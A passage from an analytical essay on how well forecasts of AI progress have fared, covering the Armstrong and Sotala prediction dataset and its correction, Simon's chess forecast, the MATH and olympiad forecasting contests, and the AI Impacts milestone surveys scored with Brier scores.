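Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, despite the 10% to 20% chance of an explosion before 2029. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and robots will fold laundry at about human speed. Erdil thus expects very fast progress on tasks with clear tests, but thinks full automation will probably take another fourteen years.

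### Who chooses the problems

If Patel is right, forecasters can worry less about how to define intelligence. Researchers would need clear sub-problems whose solutions add up to general ability, but they could work out how to combine those solutions by trial and error, as happened in evolution. Missing ideas would still matter, but finding them would depend partly on repetitive work, and the rate would depend on the number of chips and agents, which forecasters can count.

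If choosing the sub-problems is the hard part, then whether the AI problem is well defined still matters when AI systems do the research. A system told to lower the loss has a well-defined problem, but one told to make progress towards general intelligence has to decide what counts as progress, and it inherits whatever confusion people have about that. Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten raised a related possibility with Patel, that today's combination of transformers and reinforcement learning may be far from the best learning system a chip could run. Agents that tested every small variation on the current approach might then improve it for years without finding the better one.

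Suppose human-level AI has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 if solving clear sub-problems is enough to reach it, and a 10% chance if it isn't. A forecaster who thinks there is a 40% chance that it is enough should put the overall probability at 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 38%. One who thinks the chance is 70% should put it at 59%. Another solved conjecture would barely change either view, because both forecasters already expect AI to solve conjectures. A better experiment would be to give a team of AI agents a fixed budget of chips, let it choose its own research questions for six months, and compare the resulting model with one from a human team with the same budget.

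## Whether clearly defined targets have been forecast better

The arguments for and against giving a date for human-level AI both depend on the assumption that it is easier to predict when a clear target will be reached than a vague one. People have made forecasts about both kinds of target since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed, so we can check whether the clear targets were forecast better.

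Defining a target clearly could let people score a forecast afterwards, because they would agree on what counts as the event. It might also make the forecast more accurate, but that is a separate question, since a forecast that can be scored can still be wrong.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The best-known study of forecasts for the vague target is the one that Armstrong and Sotala published in 2012. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year:

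- If the forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year.
- If the forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the source reported several experts, he used the median expert's date.
- If the only date was for something slightly weaker or stronger than human-level AI, he used it without adjustment.

These rules make the forecasts comparable but discard their uncertainty. For example, McCarthy's "five to 500 years" would become a single forecast of 252 years.

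The predicted dates varied wildly, and experts often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 forecasts classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) classed as non-expert. Fifteen forecasts whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had added nothing.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The 62 "expert" forecasts were the ones marked "expert authority", which described how the forecaster arrived at the date. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others appeared in both groups, and Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, counted as a non-expert. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error because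 the data were public.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by who had made them:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but AGI researchers gave the earliest dates of any group, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

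The resemblance to failed forecasts is also weaker evidence than it seems. By 2012, a forecast made in 1965 for 1985 had failed, but one made for 2040 couldn't have. The failed group could therefore only contain forecasts that predicted fairly short waits, however good the forecasters were. The disagreement is stronger evidence, because if people's dates for the same event are fifty years apart, many of them must be badly wrong, whichever year turns out to be right.

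### Why experts should find this hard

Armstrong and Sotala also made an argument that doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeat a task often, get quick feedback, can break the problem into parts and can check their judgments against an objective analysis. Someone forecasting when human-level AI will arrive has almost none of these advantages.

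A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a hundred such forecasts can check whether it rained about seventy times. Someone who predicted in 1965 that AI would arrive in 1985 had to wait twenty years for a single result.

Breaking the problem into parts helps because a forecaster can check the parts before the whole. Nobody can yet score Cotra's date for transformative AI, but measurements have already shown which of her growth rates was wrong. A person with only a feeling that AI is twenty years away can't find specific errors this way, and a surprising number of the forecasts in the collection were based on feelings.

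A clear target gives forecasters one of the advantages they lack, feedback, but only once the predicted date arrives. It doesn't make the forecasting task repetitive or show them how to break it into parts.

### What early researchers predicted

Working for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources and found some truth in the common belief that the founders of AI promised human-level machines within a few years and were humiliated.

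The statistician I. J. Good was optimistic. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 his guess was 1978, and by 1970 it was 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

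Other famous examples are less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied saying it. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But he also expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and jobs that involve meeting people, so it isn't clear that he was predicting human-level AI.

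Some forecasters were sceptical. Claude Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The largest group therefore gave dates after 2022, which have not yet proved too early.

Muehlhauser draws no strong conclusions from the collected forecasts, because so many of them come from a few sources. Of 65 individual forecasts in an edited version of the collection, five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and 23 from one person's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Most early papers on AI gave no date, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

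### Simon's three forecasts

In a 1957 talk, Simon made several predictions, some much more clearly defined than others. He said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion. He also said that in the same period a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and that in a "visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

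Only the chess forecast is easy to score. It allowed ten years, but Deep Blue's win in 1997 took forty. Whether the music forecast came true depends on which critics one asks, and the last forecast has no date.

Simon's chess forecast was bad, although the target was very clear and Shannon had already published a solution in principle. Simon misjudged how difficult a feasible method would be and how many resources it would take, which can't be worked out from the rules of chess. Turing's 50-year forecast for his imitation game, a less clearly defined target, was off by about 25 years, a much smaller error in proportion.

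### A benchmark that jumped in a day

Forecasts of AI test scores have clearer targets than almost any forecast from the 1950s, and they include probabilities. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley set up a contest for professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. One question was about MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best AI then scored 6.9%. Someone had told the group that the test was pointless because it was far beyond what AI could do.

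The contestants predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and over 50% for June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the second figure was so high. On 30 June 2022, the day the first question closed, Google published a score of 50.3%. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI Forecasting One Year In* that this score was far out in the tail of the contestants' probability distribution. A separate group of forecasters with a strong record, whom Steinhardt had paid about $2,500, had considered such a score somewhat high even for 2026.

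The size of the miss was partly luck. Until that day the best score had been about 7%. If Google had waited until 1 July, the forecast would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. A precise deadline makes a forecast easy to judge, but when progress comes in jumps, one result can be a misleading guide to how well the forecaster understood what was happening.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts by estimating how much each likely improvement would add. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the result on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, was at the 66th. Both were well within the range he expected. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that Metaculus did slightly better, but that the Hypermind contestants missed badly on MMLU for the second year running. Feedback may have helped some people,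 though two questions are too few to show much. The best MATH score before 2025 was 94.8%, according to *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021).

### Gold at the mathematical olympiad

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%.

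One surprise of that size is only weak evidence of poor calibration, because a well-calibrated forecaster who gives a 2.3% chance to each of many unrelated events should see about one in 43 of them happen. But the superforecasters also gave chances of only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results on three other AI tests. If the four results were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'. They weren't independent, since better language models raised all four scores, so the forecasters seem to have made one large mistake rather than four separate ones.

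Luck mattered here too. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the contest usually has two hard problems but had only one that year, which the AI systems failed to solve. With a more typical set, they might have missed gold, and the forecast would have looked sensible until July 2026, when several AI systems got a perfect 42 out of 42, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

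Forecasters in the same tournament also erred in the opposite direction, on a target at least as clear as a gold medal. Superforecasters expected the world to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

### Thirty-two milestones, asked twice

AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the same 32 milestones in 2016 and 2022, using identical wording, so the two panels can be compared. Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 panel's forecasts in February 2023 using the *Brier score*, the average of (p − x)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

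The 2016 panel scored 0.21. Levermore estimates that it had expected about nine of the 32 milestones by then, and ten had happened. The panel's forecast of the overall pace was impressive, but its forecast of which milestones would come first was less so, since giving every milestone a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21 (10/32 × 22/32 ≈ 0.21). Levermore rounded probabilities down, which probably made the panel look slightly worse than it was.

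The 2022 panel did much worse. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander counts nine milestones that came earlier than the panel's median dates. None could have come later, because the panel's earliest date was 2024 and Alexander was writing in 2023. But eight of the nine fell outside the panel's 90% confidence intervals. The panel expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had already beaten champions in 2019. It expected five milestones to take four to ten years, but ChatGPT reached them three months after the survey.

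Alexander suggests that respondents picked a number of years that sounded right for a problem of that difficulty, whatever the current year was. The median forecast date moved by three years between the surveys. It would have moved by six if respondents had named the same number of years each time, and not at all if they had been forecasting a fixed date. On this view, the 2016 panel was partly lucky, because six or seven years happened to be about right.

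The milestones were also less clear than they look. Levermore judged that ten had happened but gave a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. Alexander counted a high-school history essay as done in 2023, while Levermore did not. Even when a milestone is one sentence about a single task, a judge has to decide details such as whose essay counts and what mark it needs.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The table compares these cases with some from a survey of 421 people who forecast AI progress for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. "Too fast" means the forecasters expected more progress than occurred.

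| Target | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion | By 1967 (made in 1957) | 1997 | Too fast |
| MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
| MMLU score, June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% | Too slow |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool AI, June 2022 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Too fast |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% and 8.6% chance | Happened | Too slow |
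| Beating the best *Angry Birds* players | 2020 (2016 panel) | Not by 2023 | Too fast |
| Proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 (2016 panel), 2037 (2022 panel) | 2026 at the latest | Too slow |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
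| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |

The 2016 panel's range for the theorem forecast was wide enough to include what happened, since the panel gave a 10% chance by 2026. The forecast looks like the worst in the table because its median was off by forty years.

### Being scored and being right

Clearly defined targets make forecasts easier to score. Without one, nobody could have measured how far the contestants' forecasts were from the MATH result, and Steinhardt would have had less to learn from. By contrast, only 45 of the 2022 panel's 740 members had also answered in 2016, so most had never had a forecast on these milestones scored.

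People can score forecasts of a vague target as long as it is far away. Everyone agreed in 1989 that Good's artificial brain hadn't arrived. Scoring becomes difficult when the target is close, and is difficult now that some researchers say human-level AI is already here.

The evidence that clarity makes forecasts more accurate is much weaker. The most accurate forecasts in the table were made only a year ahead, for the end of 2025, on tests that already had recent scores to extrapolate. OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's training loss, for a method already in use, was more accurate still. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) similarly reports that his own forecasts were best in familiar areas and where he had numbers to extrapolate. Simon had a clear target but no trend to extrapolate.

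In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. A known method and a steady trend seem to matter more than a clear target. A clear target still matters, though, because forecasters can only extrapolate a quantity that has been defined.

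A fair test would compare forecasts of clear and vague targets over the same length of time. Most scored forecasts of benchmarks cover no more than a few years, while most forecasts of human-level AI cover decades, and long forecasts would probably be worse even if the targets were equally clear. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

A good record on clear targets also does not show who is right about the vague target of human-level AI. In the 2025 survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the clear targets about as well as people who expected it later. People can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about how much those scores have to do with human-level AI.

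### Which forecasts people remember

Simon's chess forecast is famous because it was wrong, and the MATH and olympiad forecasts attracted attention because the results were startling. A list of famous cases therefore makes forecasters look worse than they are. It may also exaggerate any change from early optimism to recent caution.

The best check on whether clearly defined targets have been forecast better is a set of forecasts that weren't selected for being interesting. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed all the questions that had clear answers by June 2023, which were 69 of the 111 in a tournament with prize money. Overall, forecasters showed no bias towards fast or slow progress. They underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers.

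Their accuracy was poor. About 70% of the forecasts did better than spreading probability evenly over the range of possible answers, but the average score was well below the site's average for questions of the same type. *Exploring Metaculus’s AI Track Record* is slightly more encouraging. It covers 152 resolved AI questions and finds that the forecasts clearly beat simple baselines.

Recent forecasters have been too cautious about AI's test scores, especially in mathematics, but not about everything. Levermore found that AI had moved faster in writing and programming than the 2016 panel expected, but slower in robotics and games. Early forecasters were too optimistic about chess. Some were also too optimistic about human-level AI, but the 1972 survey suggests that many of their colleagues weren't.

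Levermore tried shifting all the 2016 milestone forecasts later, then earlier, and both adjustments made them less accurate. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5, a correction that the overoptimistic forecasts of the 1960s might suggest, worsened the Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.27. Dividing every wait by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29.
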